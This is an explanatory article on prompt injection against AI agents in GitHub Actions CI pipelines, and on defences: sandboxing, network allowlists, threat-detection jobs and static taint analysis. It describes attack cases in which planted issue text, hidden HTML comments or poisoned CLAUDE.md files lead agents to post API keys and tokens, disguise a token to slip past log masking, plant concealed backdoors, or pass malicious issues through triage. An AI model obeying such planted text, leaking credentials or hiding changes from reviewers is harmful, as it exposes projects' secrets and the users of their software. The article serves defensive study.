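# Threat detection, sandboxing and network allowlists for AI agents in CI pipelines

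## What is an AI agent in a CI pipeline, and how can repository text steer it?

In continuous integration (CI), programmers frequently merge their changes into a shared repository, and machines test each change. The repository holds a project's files and their history. A CI pipeline is the automation that builds, tests or otherwise processes the repository whenever something happens in it. GitHub, a code-hosting service, has a built-in CI service called GitHub Actions, where some projects now also run AI agents. An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a shell or the GitHub interface, to carry out a task. It can do work that fixed scripts do badly, like judging what a bug report is about. To do this, it has to read text written by strangers, and that text can change what the agent does.

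### An agent that labels issues

Suppose a project wants a label on every new issue. An issue is a post on the repository's page that reports a fault or asks for a feature. Labels such as "bug" or "question" help the maintainers, who run the project, sort them. GitHub's introduction to Actions uses automatic labelling as an example.

Opening an issue is an *event*. A *workflow* is a file in the repository that sets out which event starts the automation and which *steps* to run. Each step is a shell script or a ready-made component. Steps are grouped into one or more *jobs*, and each job runs on a temporary machine called a *runner*. Steps in the same job share a runner, so one step can use what an earlier step left behind. Separate jobs normally have separate runners, and they run in parallel unless the author makes one wait for another.

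In the labelling workflow, one step starts the agent. The agent's software sends the model a text that combines the maintainers' instructions (pick the label that fits) with the issue's title and body. The model replies with text that may include a request to use a tool, such as searching older issues or attaching the label "bug". The software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model, repeating this until a reply contains no tool request. The agent can classify a post about a page going white on save as a bug report even though the word "bug" never appears. A script that looked for keywords could label issues more crudely, but it would miss that post.

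Attaching a label changes the repository, so the job needs a credential. A *secret* is any credential available to a workflow, such as an access token or an API key. GitHub automatically creates one secret, the GITHUB_TOKEN, at the start of each job. Its permissions are limited to the repository that contains the workflow. It expires when the job finishes, and on GitHub's own runners it lasts at most six hours. GitHub also prevents most actions taken with this token, including attaching a label, from starting another workflow. The labeller usually needs a second secret, the API key for the company that serves the model, which does not expire when the job finishes.

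A maintainer can set all this up by hand or use GitHub Agentic Workflows, an open-source system that does it under fixed constraints and began in the company's research group, GitHub Next. The maintainer writes a file with a header of settings (event, permissions, tools) followed by instructions in ordinary English, and a compiler turns the file into a standard Actions workflow. GitHub's *How They Work* shows an example file for commenting on new issues. The default model provider is GitHub Copilot, with Claude, Codex and Gemini as alternatives. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* that the system entered technical preview in February 2026 and public preview in June, before its general release on 28 October. GitHub has not disclosed how many projects use it.

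### Who can start a run, and what the run can reach

Outsiders cannot push changes directly to a project's repository. They make a *fork*, which is a copy under their own account, edit it, and open a *pull request* to propose their edits to the project. Maintainers like to test these changes before spending time on a review, which means running a stranger's code.

GitHub offers two events for running a workflow on a pull request from a fork. With `pull_request`, the run uses the workflow file from the pull request's merge commit, so the outsider controls even the workflow. According to GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*, GitHub therefore gives these runs a read-only GITHUB_TOKEN, withholds other secrets, and applies approval policies to keep strangers from abusing its computers. Hostile code can still run, but there is little for it to steal. With `pull_request_target`, GitHub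 takes the workflow from the project's default branch, which outsiders cannot change, so it supplies the project's secrets and a token that can write. This suits chores such as labelling pull requests. It becomes dangerous when the workflow downloads and runs the fork's code, often because the tests need a credential. The stranger's build script then runs with the project's secrets, a pattern security researchers call a "pwn request".

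Fork runs get no secrets by default, but RunsOn, a vendor of CI runners, points out that administrators of private repositories can choose to give these runs secrets and tokens with write access. A pull request from a branch inside the same repository gets the usual secrets because its author already has write access.

During 2026 GitHub restricted the riskier event. In June, version 7 of the standard component for downloading code began to refuse the common forms of the pwn request (GitHub, 2026). GitHub later announced that public repositories would block the event from December 2, a month later than first planned, unless a policy explicitly allows it (*pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026).

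Neither change affects the labelling agent, because an issue triggers its run. The table below follows the matrix in cynarski.dev's *Triggers and Privilege* (2026).

| Event | Who can set it off | GITHUB_TOKEN | Other secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pull_request`, branch of the same repository | Collaborators | Read and write | Yes |
| `pull_request`, from a fork | Anyone | Read-only | No |
| `pull_request_target` | Anyone with a fork | Read and write | Yes |
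| `issues`, `issue_comment` | Anyone | Read and write | Yes |

The labeller belongs in the last row. Anyone can open an issue, and the run that follows can have the same access as one started by a trusted colleague. Write access is the maximum, and whoever writes the workflow can lower it. Slashdot's *Python Devs Document 'De-fanging Dangerous Triggers In GitHub Actions'* (2026) quotes two security developers at the Python Software Foundation who warn about this kind of event, which lets a stranger start a workflow that may have access to secrets. They say it has repeatedly caused real incidents.

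The danger in ordinary automation is running what a stranger supplied, so GitHub's advice on `pull_request_target` is to inspect a fork's code only as data and never run it. That advice gives much less protection with an agent, because an agent decides what to do next based on the data it reads.

### Why instructions and data run together

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts what comes next. The maintainers' instructions, the issue and the results of tool calls all become parts of that sequence. Developers put markers between the parts to show where each came from, and they train models to give priority to instructions from the operator, in this case the maintainers. This training works much of the time, but the priority is a learned tendency that nothing in the machinery enforces. Databases once had a similar weakness.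 Engineers fixed it by sending the command and the user's values separately, so that the database never interprets a value as a command. Language models in general use have no equivalent separation.

The task itself also makes it hard to keep issue text from steering the agent. The right label depends on what the issue says, so the issue must be able to influence the model. Many legitimate issues also contain requests. For example, someone may ask the maintainers to close a post as a duplicate or look at a particular file first. Such a request can't be distinguished from a hostile one by its grammar. The difference lies in who is asking and whether the project would want the request carried out, and the text alone often doesn't show either.

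In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads, to make the agent act on the attacker's behalf. In the labelling example, the attacker would put these instructions in the body of an issue. The agent could then do only what the job's token and tools allow, and the effect might be no worse than a wrong label.

An injection can leak private data when three conditions hold: the agent has access to the data, it reads untrusted content (text or files that someone outside the project can place where the agent will read them), and it can send information out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. GitHub's *Under the hood*, an account of the security design of GitHub Agentic Workflows, describes a scenario that meets all three conditions. After an injection, an agent with shell tools can search configuration files,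 login keys and workflow logs for credentials, then upload them to the web or write them into a public issue or comment. Posting them in an issue or comment requires no connection to any site but GitHub, so a project that blocks every other domain can still leak credentials if its agent can post in public.

The leak fails if any one condition is missing. The labeller can hardly avoid untrusted content, since its job is to read new issues, so the remaining defences are to keep private data away from it and limit how it can send data out. GitHub notes that an agent without secrets can still overwhelm maintainers with pointless issues and pull requests or add objectionable links. For that, an attacker only needs the agent to read untrusted content and have some write permission.

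### What GitHub assumes about the agent

GitHub starts from the premise that everything in an ordinary workflow runs in one trust domain. Tokens and API keys sit in environment variables and configuration files on the runner, where every process can read them. This is convenient for scripts that the project wrote itself, and GitHub calls it a feature because components combine easily and run fast. But if an agent runs on the same machine, a single successful prompt injection gives an attacker access to everything there, including other tools' credentials, and lets them contact any host.

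So in their threat model, the engineers assume that the agent will try to read and write what it should not, communicate over unintended channels, and abuse the channels it is allowed to use. The model covers this behaviour whether an attacker or a bug causes it.

GitHub's *Security Architecture* assumes an adversary who can take over an untrusted component, such as the agent's container, and make it do anything its privileges allow. The adversary may attack the memory of other components, or try to disrupt the control logic by departing from the expected sequence of work, but cannot break the hardware or the cryptography. The guarantees also require the runner's virtual machine and kernel, the container runtime, and three privileged containers to be sound. Those containers are the network firewall, a relay for traffic to the model, and the MCP gateway, through which the agent reaches outside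 tools using the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools.

GitHub's threat model excludes side channels and covert channels. A side channel leaks information through a by-product of computing, such as how long an operation takes. A covert channel carries a message through something not designed for messages, such as the timing of permitted requests. Designers of secure systems often exclude both because they are very hard to close. The boundary is unclear here, because GitHub counts "unintended channels" as part of the threat but doesn't explain how they differ from covert channels. A connection to a forbidden server is clearly in scope, while data hidden in the timing of allowed requests is presumably not.

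The design also depends on the project's own configuration. GitHub lists misconfiguration and overly permissive settings among the ways its guarantees can fail, and according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), the protections do not cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. A maintainer who gives the labelling agent its own write token therefore loses much of the protection described in the threat model.

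### Where a check can stand

Checks can run at four points between the writing of a workflow and a change to the repository. At the first, before any issue arrives, a tool can examine the workflow file for dangerous combinations of event, permission and step. GitHub's compiler, in strict mode, rejects files that specify write permissions. Because no attack text exists yet, this check can only assess what an attack could reach.

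After an issue arrives, software can clean or withhold its content before the model receives it. This second check has to rely on the text or on facts about its author.

The third place is around the running agent. A sandbox confines the agent to part of the machine, and a network allowlist lets it connect only to named internet domains. Both limit what the agent can do regardless of what it has read, so neither depends on detecting an injection.

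The changes that the agent proposes come last. In GitHub's design, the agent's job has read-only permissions, so the labeller cannot attach a label itself. Instead, it files a request, which the system holds until the agent has finished. A separate threat detection job then inspects the held requests and passes or fails them. If they pass, another job with its own write permission attaches the label. Rojas describes the same order in the October release.

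The threat detection job runs after the agent has worked but before the agent's changes take effect. "Before the agent acts" can therefore mean either before the model reads anything or before its changes are applied. A filter that runs before the model reads anything can keep planted text away from it. By the time threat detection runs, the agent has read the text, run its commands and made whatever network requests the sandbox allowed. A failing verdict will then stop a bad label or a malicious pull request, but it cannot retrieve data that has already left the runner.

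## Which attacks are the layers meant to catch?

Security researchers have used planted text to make agents from Google, Anthropic and GitHub leak credentials, and strangers have tried the same on live projects. Nearly all the confirmed successes were in controlled tests. The clearest case of real damage is an unauthorised software release at Cline, a company that makes a coding agent. But Cline's own account does not prove that the intruder got in through an agent.

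### Where planted text gets in

The simplest entry point is the visible text in the title, body and comments of an issue or pull request. Many workflows copy this text straight into the agent's prompt. A maintainer might spot a hostile post, but the agent often starts as soon as the post appears.

An attacker can also write text that the maintainer won't see. GitHub doesn't display HTML comments, which are notes inside a post's source text, but an agent that receives the source gets them in full. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to AI. They found only 43 attacks, 39 in issues and four in pull requests. The hidden text typically followed a plausible bug report or typo fix.

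Hidden text also tends to stay online. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 posts were still up with the hidden text intact, and only one of the attacked projects had deleted the post aimed at it. Closing an issue doesn't remove its text, so an agent that searches old issues can still read it. The count leaves out attacks in visible text, and any in commit messages, code or agents' instruction files.

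An attacker can also put instructions in the files on a pull request's branch. If the workflow gives the agent a copy of an outsider's branch, the agent may read anything in it. The agent's software loads CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md as the project's own instructions, so an attacker who edits one of these files can instruct the agent with the maintainers' authority. *GitInject* (Isbarov et al., 2026), a study of eleven attacks run against live workflows using four AI providers, treats this config-file injection as the central structural failure. At least one attacker has tried it outside a test. In February 2026, an automated GitHub account called hackerbot-claw attacked a series of open-source projects. Upwind's *hackerbot-claw Operation Review* describes one attempt, through a CLAUDE.md file that an AI reviewer read, in which the attacker stole no token.

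A project's maintainers write its README and visitors' agents read it, so an attack in a README comes from the project itself rather than an outsider. Nakibly and Babo found attacks in the READMEs of four of the two million most popular repositories. In one, the project's lead developer had hidden an instruction for visiting agents to buy a cryptocurrency token. Attacks of this kind pose little danger to a CI agent reading its own project's README.

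### What the attacker wants

Of the 43 attacks, 19 were attempts to steal secrets. In one from July 2026, the attacker put a hidden comment in an ordinary-looking bug report in the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. The attacker tried to get the agent that looks for duplicate issues to use its shell to copy the job's GITHUB_TOKEN into the workflow's environment, disguised so that GitHub's log masking would not recognise it. Any later step that printed or posted the value would have published the token. Attacks can also target private source code. One called GitLost leaked private repositories despite GitHub's layers.

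Another 16 attacks tried to use the agent's privileges for the attacker's benefit without stealing from it. They were less varied than the count suggests, because one account filed 11 of them in one day, as issues in its own repositories. The account asked any agent that took on one of these issues to follow it and star all its repositories before starting work, which would make the account look popular.

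An unauthorised change to code is more serious. The owner of Kings_Herald, a small game bot, uses a coding agent to implement feature requests, which the bot files as issues on behalf of its users. One user's request for a new command included a hidden instruction to add a backdoor that would give that user a million points, and to conceal it from reviewers. The attack relies on the agent treating a user's request as a specification and needs no technical trick.

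The remaining eight attacks tried to manipulate the decisions of agents that screen issues. Some projects use these agents to stop untrusted content by deciding whether an issue is safe or worth passing on for further work. In Microsoft's agent-framework repository, an attack used a hidden note, disguised as an internal message, to tell the triage agent that someone had already reviewed the issue and that the agent should let it through.

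A corrupted verdict is also hard for the other layers to detect. A thief has to get the secret out, and a backdoor has to appear in the proposed code, but a false "pass" looks exactly like a correct one, and the agent can produce it without any unusual tool or network connection. In the *GitInject* tests, restricting the agent's tools blocked the theft of secrets through the shell, but attackers could still manipulate the agent's judgments.

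Another goal is "denial of wallet", which means running up the project's bill for the model. Each pass through the agent's loop is another paid request, so an attacker who can start or prolong runs can cost the project money even if the agent never leaks or changes anything. Nakibly and Babo sort their attacks into three groups, none of which is about costs, so for now the evidence for this goal comes from tests.

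Many of the attackers had studied their targets. Of the 43 attacks, 24 addressed a particular agent that the targeted project runs, most often one that triages issues. Nine named that agent's real tools or output fields, which appear only in the project's workflow definitions. Anyone can read those definitions in a public repository. Nineteen of the attacks targeted projects of six large companies (Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and Elastic).

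### PromptPwnd, December 2025

Aikido Security, which sells code-scanning tools, disclosed a risky pattern in GitHub and GitLab workflows. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* described workflows that put untrusted content into an agent's prompt, gave the agent valuable secrets, and let it run shell commands or write to issues and pull requests. Aikido said at least five Fortune 500 companies were affected, and it described one case, Google's, in detail.

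Google used an agent to triage issues in the Gemini CLI repository. The agent had access to a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud access token, and a GITHUB_TOKEN that could write to issues and pull requests. Its configuration allowed only four shell commands, one to print text and three to view, edit and comment on issues. With these commands, the agent could still leak a secret by writing it into a public issue.

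Aikido's researchers tested this on a private fork with test credentials. They submitted an issue with planted instructions, and the model wrote the API key and GitHub token into the issue's body. The same method could have exposed the Cloud token. Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report.

Other vendors' agents had safer defaults, which a project could switch off. Anthropic's Claude Code action normally runs only when the person who triggered it has write access to the repository, but one setting lets it run for anyone. Daelman called that setting extremely dangerous, because in Aikido's tests an attacker who could trigger such a workflow could almost always extract a privileged GITHUB_TOKEN. This was true even when the workflow kept the issue's text out of the prompt and Claude fetched it with its own tools.

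OpenAI's Codex action has the same restriction on who can start it, and by default it also removes the agent's administrator rights on the runner. Daelman considered it vulnerable only where a project had changed both settings. GitHub's AI Inference, a simpler component for sending prompts to a model, became risky when maintainers connected it to GitHub's MCP server, because injected text could then trigger actions using a privileged token.

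Aikido presented PromptPwnd as the first confirmed real-world demonstration that prompt injection can compromise a CI pipeline. Google's workflow did contain the flaw, but the leak happened in a copy, and the researchers accessed no valid Google token. The bug also shows that a short list of allowed tools does not prevent leaks if any tool on it can write where a stranger can read.

### The Cline release, February 2026

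On 21 December 2025, Cline added a workflow that used the Claude Code action to triage new issues. The workflow turned on the setting that lets any GitHub user start the agent, and it gave the agent a shell. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) compares this setup to giving every GitHub user shell access.

The triage job could read the repository and write to issues, but it couldn't push code. However, it shared a cache with Cline's nightly release workflow, which ran on a separate runner and had access to the secrets for publishing Cline's software. GitHub Actions keeps files in this cache so that later runs don't have to download or build them again. An attacker who took over the triage agent could push the genuine files out of the cache and put altered ones in their place. The release workflow would then load the altered files and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing secrets.

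Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act on the report until Khan published the findings on 9 February. It then removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one active. Staff checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed token.

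Eight days later, someone used the compromised npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The release added only an instruction to install OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on the user's machine. Cline withdrew it after about eight hours. Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* reports roughly 4,000 downloads.

The damage was small, mostly because of what the intruder chose to publish. Cline found that the program itself was identical to the previous version, and Cline describes OpenClaw as legitimate software. The intruder could have used the same token to publish something much worse. Cline also audited every release from the period of exposure and found no other unauthorised one.

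Cline explains how an attacker could have gone from an issue title to the publishing secrets, and establishes that someone used an exposed token, but does not trace how that person obtained it. Cline credits Khan with finding signs of compromise in its nightly workflows, which makes the route through the cache more plausible. The incident is strong evidence that an agent with few permissions can endanger a release, but weaker evidence that a prompt injection caused this compromise.

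Cline responded by abandoning AI triage and limiting any future automation of this kind to read-only work without a shell. It stopped using the cache in workflows that handle publishing credentials, and it replaced its long-lived npm token with a system in which each release carries cryptographic proof of the workflow run and source code that produced it. Inspecting the agent's proposed labels and comments after it ran would not have helped much against the attack path Cline describes, because changes to the cache don't appear in them.

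### Comment and Control, April 2026

Security engineer Aonan Guan worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University on Comment and Control, a set of attacks against three vendors' products. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* lists the products as Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. The name plays on "command and control", the usual term for the server an intruder uses to direct hacked machines. These attacks needed no such server because the attacker sent instructions and received stolen credentials through GitHub.

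SecurityV0's *The Incident* (2026) explains that in all three products, text that any outsider could write went into the agent's prompt during a run that also had access to the workflow's secrets and tools. The text could be a pull request title, an issue body, a comment, or an HTML comment inside one of these.

The researchers attacked Anthropic's agent, which reviews pull requests for security flaws, by putting their instruction in a pull request's title. The agent then posted its own API key as a comment, according to OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*. Under GitHub's rules for forks, an outsider could reach the key only if the project used `pull_request_target` or otherwise supplied secrets to fork runs.

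Google's agent had no such protection, because the fork rules do not apply to issues. The attack used an issue title and other planted text to make the agent publicly post its Gemini API key. Google paid a bounty of $1,337, according to the copy of Guan's post on ThreatCluster.

GitHub's agent was the hardest of the three. A user can assign it an issue, and it then writes code and opens a pull request on its own. The other two products relied on the model's training and on warnings in the prompt. GitHub had added three layers around the running agent:

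- Environment filtering, to keep credentials away from the agent.
- Secret scanning, to catch credentials in what it produces.
- A network firewall, to limit where it can connect.

Guan reports getting past all three layers. This result is most relevant to the designs that follow, because these layers don't depend on the model resisting the text. It shows that even three such layers don't guarantee protection, though they may still be useful. The firewall, for example, could not block GitHub, because a coding agent needs it for its work.

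The vendors handled the reports as product bugs through their bounty programmes. None of the three flaws received a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Many scanning tools depend on that catalogue, so a project running an affected version might get no automatic warning.

How serious such flaws are also depends on how much access the product starts with. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic rated flaws in its Claude Code GitHub action 7.8 on CVSS, a ten-point severity scale, and paid a bounty for them. By default, that action's workflow can read and write a repository's code, issues, pull requests, discussions and workflow files, which makes the default that Daelman described, keeping strangers from starting the agent, especially important.

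### Attempts with an unknown result

The 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo collected were more than demonstrations, since they were aimed at real projects or other people's agents. The study doesn't establish that they caused harm, because it records what people posted, and the posts alone don't show whether an agent obeyed.

Some of the attackers were probably researchers. Six of the attacks sent data to services that security testers like because they record every request. Several of the targets run public bug-bounty programmes. The accounts were also well established, with a median age of 2.8 years among the 35 that still exist, and only two were less than a month old when they posted. Nakibly and Babo still count their posts as attacks, since the recording services can receive a real secret as easily as a fake one. They left out harmless posts that were plainly tests.

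A replay against five current models tested whether the 43 attacks could have worked, using simulated tools that recorded each requested action without carrying it out. Four of the models never followed the planted instructions. The fifth, gpt-5.6-luna, a small and fast model, followed them fully or partly in eight cases, seven of which targeted a triage agent. This weakness matters because projects tend to choose small models for work that runs on every new issue. The replay only approximated real conditions, since each model gave a single response and the system prompts imitated the real projects' prompts without reproducing them.

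### Attacks that need no agent

A post that looks just like a prompt injection may have nothing to do with AI. On 1 September 2026, someone placed commands hidden in HTML in at least 83 issues, pull requests and comments across 61 repositories, targeting ordinary shell scripts. *83 hidden commands in GitHub issues and PRs targeted CI* (rulestack, 2026) reports that the security company Radware found them.

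Some workflows paste the text of an issue into a script just before the script runs. The shell can't separate the pasted text from the rest of the script, so it executes any command the issue contains. This is called shell injection. As in prompt injection, instructions and data arrive together, but shell injection has a reliable remedy. The workflow can store the issue's text in an environment variable, which a correctly written script handles purely as data. Google's triage workflow did this in the PromptPwnd case, which protected the shell, but the model still received the attacker's text and acted on it.

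Nakibly and Babo of Radware treat shell injection as a separate class of attack and removed 30 such posts from their results. The distinction also matters for defence, because when no agent runs, an agent's sandbox has nothing to confine and a threat detection job has no proposed change to inspect. The fault is in the workflow file, where a tool can look for it before anyone posts anything.

Attacks that don't go through an AI agent have also done more confirmed damage. The hackerbot-claw campaign included that one attempt on an AI reviewer, but Orca Security lists other targets that the attacker reached through branch names, file names and scripts. Upwind reports that the attacker stole tokens and used them to push commits, delete releases and alter workflows. The Hacker News reports that in May 2026 a campaign called Megalodon pushed 5,718 malicious commits to 5,561 repositories within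 six hours.

Stolen credentials can also keep such a campaign going, since an attacker who already has a token with write access doesn't need to manipulate an agent. *Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026) describes a program that spread through stolen tokens in the autumn of 2026. It ran in more than 1,800 repositories and collected CI secrets and cloud credentials.

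## Can a vulnerable workflow be found before it runs?

The workflow file shows much of what makes a prompt injection dangerous: the event that starts the run, the text that goes into the prompt, the agent's permissions, and the steps that use its output. A static check examines the file without running the workflow. It looks for unsafe connections, such as a path from a stranger's issue to a step that can change the repository, rather than for malicious text.

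### Two routes for a stranger's text

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, ran a check of this kind on 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. They define agentic workflow injection as a flaw that lets untrusted text from a GitHub event, such as an issue's body, enter a model's prompt or other input and then influence what the agent or a later step does with the workflow's permissions. Unlike shell injection, the attack needs only ordinary prose. The attacker in their threat model can open issues and pull requests and post comments, but can't edit workflow files, settings or secrets.

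The study distinguishes two patterns. In prompt-to-agent injection, outside text reaches the prompt of an agent that has tools and may cause the agent to misuse them. In prompt-to-script injection, outside text influences a model's answer, and a later step acts on that answer. The second pattern doesn't require an agent, since it can work with a model that only returns text if a script with write access uses that text without checking it.

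OpenAI's issue labeller for its Codex repository, which the paper presents in simplified form, contains both. When someone opens an issue, one job puts the title and body into a prompt and asks Codex to choose labels. A setting lets any GitHub user start this job. A script in a second job then reads the labels from Codex's final message and attaches them to the issue. An attacker could therefore use an issue to try to steer Codex's use of tools, or just its choice of labels. OpenAI has acknowledged the report.

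### Following the text through the labeller

The study's tool, TaintAWI, uses taint analysis, a standard technique for finding security flaws in programs. The analysis marks data that an outsider controls as tainted, follows it through the program, and raises an alert if it reaches a sensitive operation. This requires three lists. *Sources* are where tainted data enters, such as issue titles, comments and branch names. *Sinks* are where it can do harm, either the prompt of an agent with tools or a later step that edits an issue or pushes code. *Sanitizers* block the path from source to sink, and in this study they are mostly limits on who can start the run.

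The model in the middle is a problem for ordinary taint analysis, which follows a value as it moves from one variable to another. A model's answer is new text, so the trail stops at the prompt. TaintAWI gets past this with a cautious assumption: if tainted text enters a prompt, everything the model returns from that call is tainted too. On the labeller, the analysis goes like this:

1. It marks the issue's title and body as tainted.
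2. It follows them into the Codex prompt. Codex has tools, so this is already a prompt-to-agent path.
3. It marks Codex's final message as tainted.
4. It follows that message out of the first job, into an environment variable in the other job, and through the script's own variables.
5. It arrives at the command that edits the issue, which completes a prompt-to-script path.
6. It checks for a restriction on who can start the run. The one here admits everybody, so TaintAWI reports both paths.

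A sentence in the prompt telling the model to ignore injections doesn't count as a sanitizer, because nothing forces the model to obey it.

TaintAWI also needs a list of which inputs to each GitHub action (a ready-made workflow component) are prompts and which outputs come from a model. Wang and colleagues used a language model to extract this information from the documentation and code of 1,033 AI-related actions. On a random sample of 100 actions, its results matched those of human reviewers on 95.9% of the fields. The researchers also reviewed the most popular actions by hand.

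Only 21 of the 1,033 actions let a workflow's author control who may invoke them. Even after excluding the 301 actions that turned out not to use a language model, the share is under 3%. The 21 include the Claude Code action, by far the most popular, which 5,212 workflows call.

### What the scan found

TaintAWI flagged 519 workflows. The researchers reviewed each one by hand and judged 496 to be exploitable and 23 to be false alarms, a precision of 95.6%. Of the 496, 343 were previously unknown. Other people had already reported the remaining 153, which were still unfixed.

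"Exploitable" here means that a reviewer found an open path under the threat model, not that anyone attacked the live workflow. The potential harm varies widely. In 391 cases the path led to a write or other operation on GitHub, which could be as minor as a wrong label, and in 307 it led to a shell or another tool.

Some of the workflows may also be abandoned. The researchers gave priority to 187 of the unknown cases, in repositories that had at least one star or one successful workflow run. The other 156 had neither. The researchers could formally report only 85 of the 187, because the other 102 had no private channel for security reports. They received 26 replies, and maintainers accepted or fixed 24 of the cases. Two of these flaws have CVE entries and several more entries were pending, while none of the Comment and Control flaws has one.

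Most of the confirmed cases didn't involve an agent with tools. Of the 496, 393 used AI Inference, GitHub's component for sending a prompt to a model, and 419 followed the prompt-to-script pattern. A sandbox around an agent would have done little to protect these workflows, because the danger was in the ordinary script that ran after the model call.

One such script came from GitHub's own collection of starter workflows. It pasted a model's summary of a new issue directly into a shell command, in a step whose token could write to issues, so someone who could influence the summary might be able to run commands there. GitHub corrected the template in February 2026, but this didn't update the copies already in other projects. Of TaintAWI's 519 reports, 93 were copies of the old version.

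Checking the model's answer helps only if the check covers every part of it. Google's official example for scheduled triage checked that the labels the model returned were valid, but not that the issue number was one the model had been asked about, so a hostile issue could get a different issue or pull request relabelled. Google has since fixed the example.

The results also suggest that defaults matter a great deal. Nearly half of the 795 workflows that used AI Inference, which has no control over who invokes it, had a confirmed flaw. Among workflows that used the Claude Code action, which strangers can't start by default, 13 of 5,212 had one, or about one in 400. Part of the gap must come from the copied template and from differences in what people use the two components for, but the study's figures on blocked paths also suggest that defaults matter. TaintAWI found 881 workflows with a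 dangerous path before it considered restrictions, and effective restrictions closed the path in 362 of them. Of those 362, 335 had an effective restriction built into the action, only 56 had an effective check added by the workflow's author, and 29 had both.

### Simpler scanners, including Aikido's rules

When Daelman disclosed PromptPwnd, Aikido released its detection rules as open source. Anyone can run them on a workflow file with Opengrep, a free tool that searches code for patterns. According to Wang and colleagues, the rules mainly check for untrusted text placed directly in a prompt field and for certain risky Claude Code settings.

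The study compared these rules with a scanner that searches for AI-related keywords and two general taint analysers, Argus and GitHub's CodeQL. The researchers gave both analysers TaintAWI's list of prompt inputs, but not its assumption about model answers.

| Tool | Alerts | Prompt-to-agent cases found (of 103) | Prompt-to-script cases found (of 419) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection Scanner | 2,079 | 78 | 0 |
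| Aikido's rules | 1,658 | 73 | 0 |
| Argus | 831 | 66 | 0 |
| CodeQL | 1,486 | 76 | 0 |
| TaintAWI | 519 | 103 | 419 |

TaintAWI's perfect score means little, because the test cases are ones that TaintAWI had reported. The simpler tools' zeros are more informative, because they show that none of these tools could trace data through the model, although they found most of the prompt-to-agent cases. They also raised many more alerts than TaintAWI. The researchers checked 400 alerts that TaintAWI had not raised, 100 from each of the other tools, and found 13 real flaws. About 97% of the sample was false alarms, but the 13 flaws show that TaintAWI does miss some, and how many all five tools missed is unknown.

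TaintAWI analysed the whole collection in about 12 minutes on one server, which is fast enough that a project could run it on every change to a workflow.

To repair vulnerable workflows, Daelman recommends giving the agent fewer tools and keeping untrusted text out of prompts where possible, and treating the model's output as untrusted code. This advice matches the two patterns fairly closely.

### What GitHub's compiler refuses

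TaintAWI looks for mistakes in workflows whose parts people could connect however they liked. GitHub Agentic Workflows restricts how the parts can be connected. Its compiler either stops with an error or produces a standard Actions workflow, called the *lock file*.

According to GitHub's *Compilation Process*, the compiler first checks the file's header against a schema, which formally defines the available settings and their allowed values. It then checks that every expression, a placeholder that GitHub replaces with a value such as an issue number, is on an approved list. After that, it builds separate jobs for the agent, the threat detection and the writes, and works out their order.

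The compiler also pins each action to a commit hash, which always identifies the same code. Workflow authors usually refer to an action by a tag such as "v6", which whoever controls the action can move to different code. Pinning therefore protects a project from later tampering, but it doesn't ensure that the chosen version was safe.

Strict mode adds further rules and is on by default. GitHub's *Error Reference*, GitHub's *Frontmatter* and GitHub's *Glossary* list what it rejects, including:

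- write permissions for the agent, which must use safe outputs instead;
- a missing network setting, or one that allows every domain;
- an MCP server in a container without network rules of its own;
- secrets in the workflow-wide environment variables, which go straight into the agent's container;
- npm install scripts, which let a downloaded package run code;
- `pull_request_target`, unless the author turns off the automatic download of the repository's code.

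An author can turn off strict mode, but without it the workflow won't run in a public repository. It still runs in a private one, with some of these errors reduced to warnings.

GitHub's system also lets only people with write access or higher trigger a workflow by default, a restriction that most AI-related actions lack. A maintainer who wants the labeller to respond to strangers has to say so in the header. Writes go through a fixed set of safe outputs, so workflow authors don't need to write the kind of script that caused most of the prompt-to-script cases.

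The maintainer can have the compiler run three outside scanners: actionlint, which finds errors in workflow files; zizmor, which looks for security flaws such as privilege escalation; and poutine, which looks for risky third-party components.

The compiler fixes the header's settings in the lock file, but the agent's instructions load when the workflow runs. GitHub explains that a maintainer can therefore edit the instructions without recompiling. A careless new instruction, such as telling the agent to do whatever an issue asks, also takes effect without recompiling. GitHub says of compile-time checking that "it does not constrain runtime behavior".

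GitHub also offers a code-scanning feature that, according to *AI Scan for pull requests*, detects risks such as prompt injection in AI applications and agents. Turning on GitHub's other AI-based scanning doesn't enable this feature. GitHub's description gives no detection rates, so its value for agentic workflows is hard to judge.

### What the file doesn't reveal

A static check can establish that a stranger's text reaches a model, but not what the model will do with it. TaintAWI would report the same path whether the model follows every planted instruction or ignores them all, and Nakibly and Babo's replay showed that models differ in this respect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some reported paths may be hard to exploit for other reasons, such as missing secrets or repository policies that aren't in the workflow file.

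A scanner also can't predict what text will arrive, and a genuine bug report takes the same path through the labeller as an attack. A project that wants an agent to read strangers' issues has to leave that path open, so the useful response to the alert is to limit what the agent can access and do.

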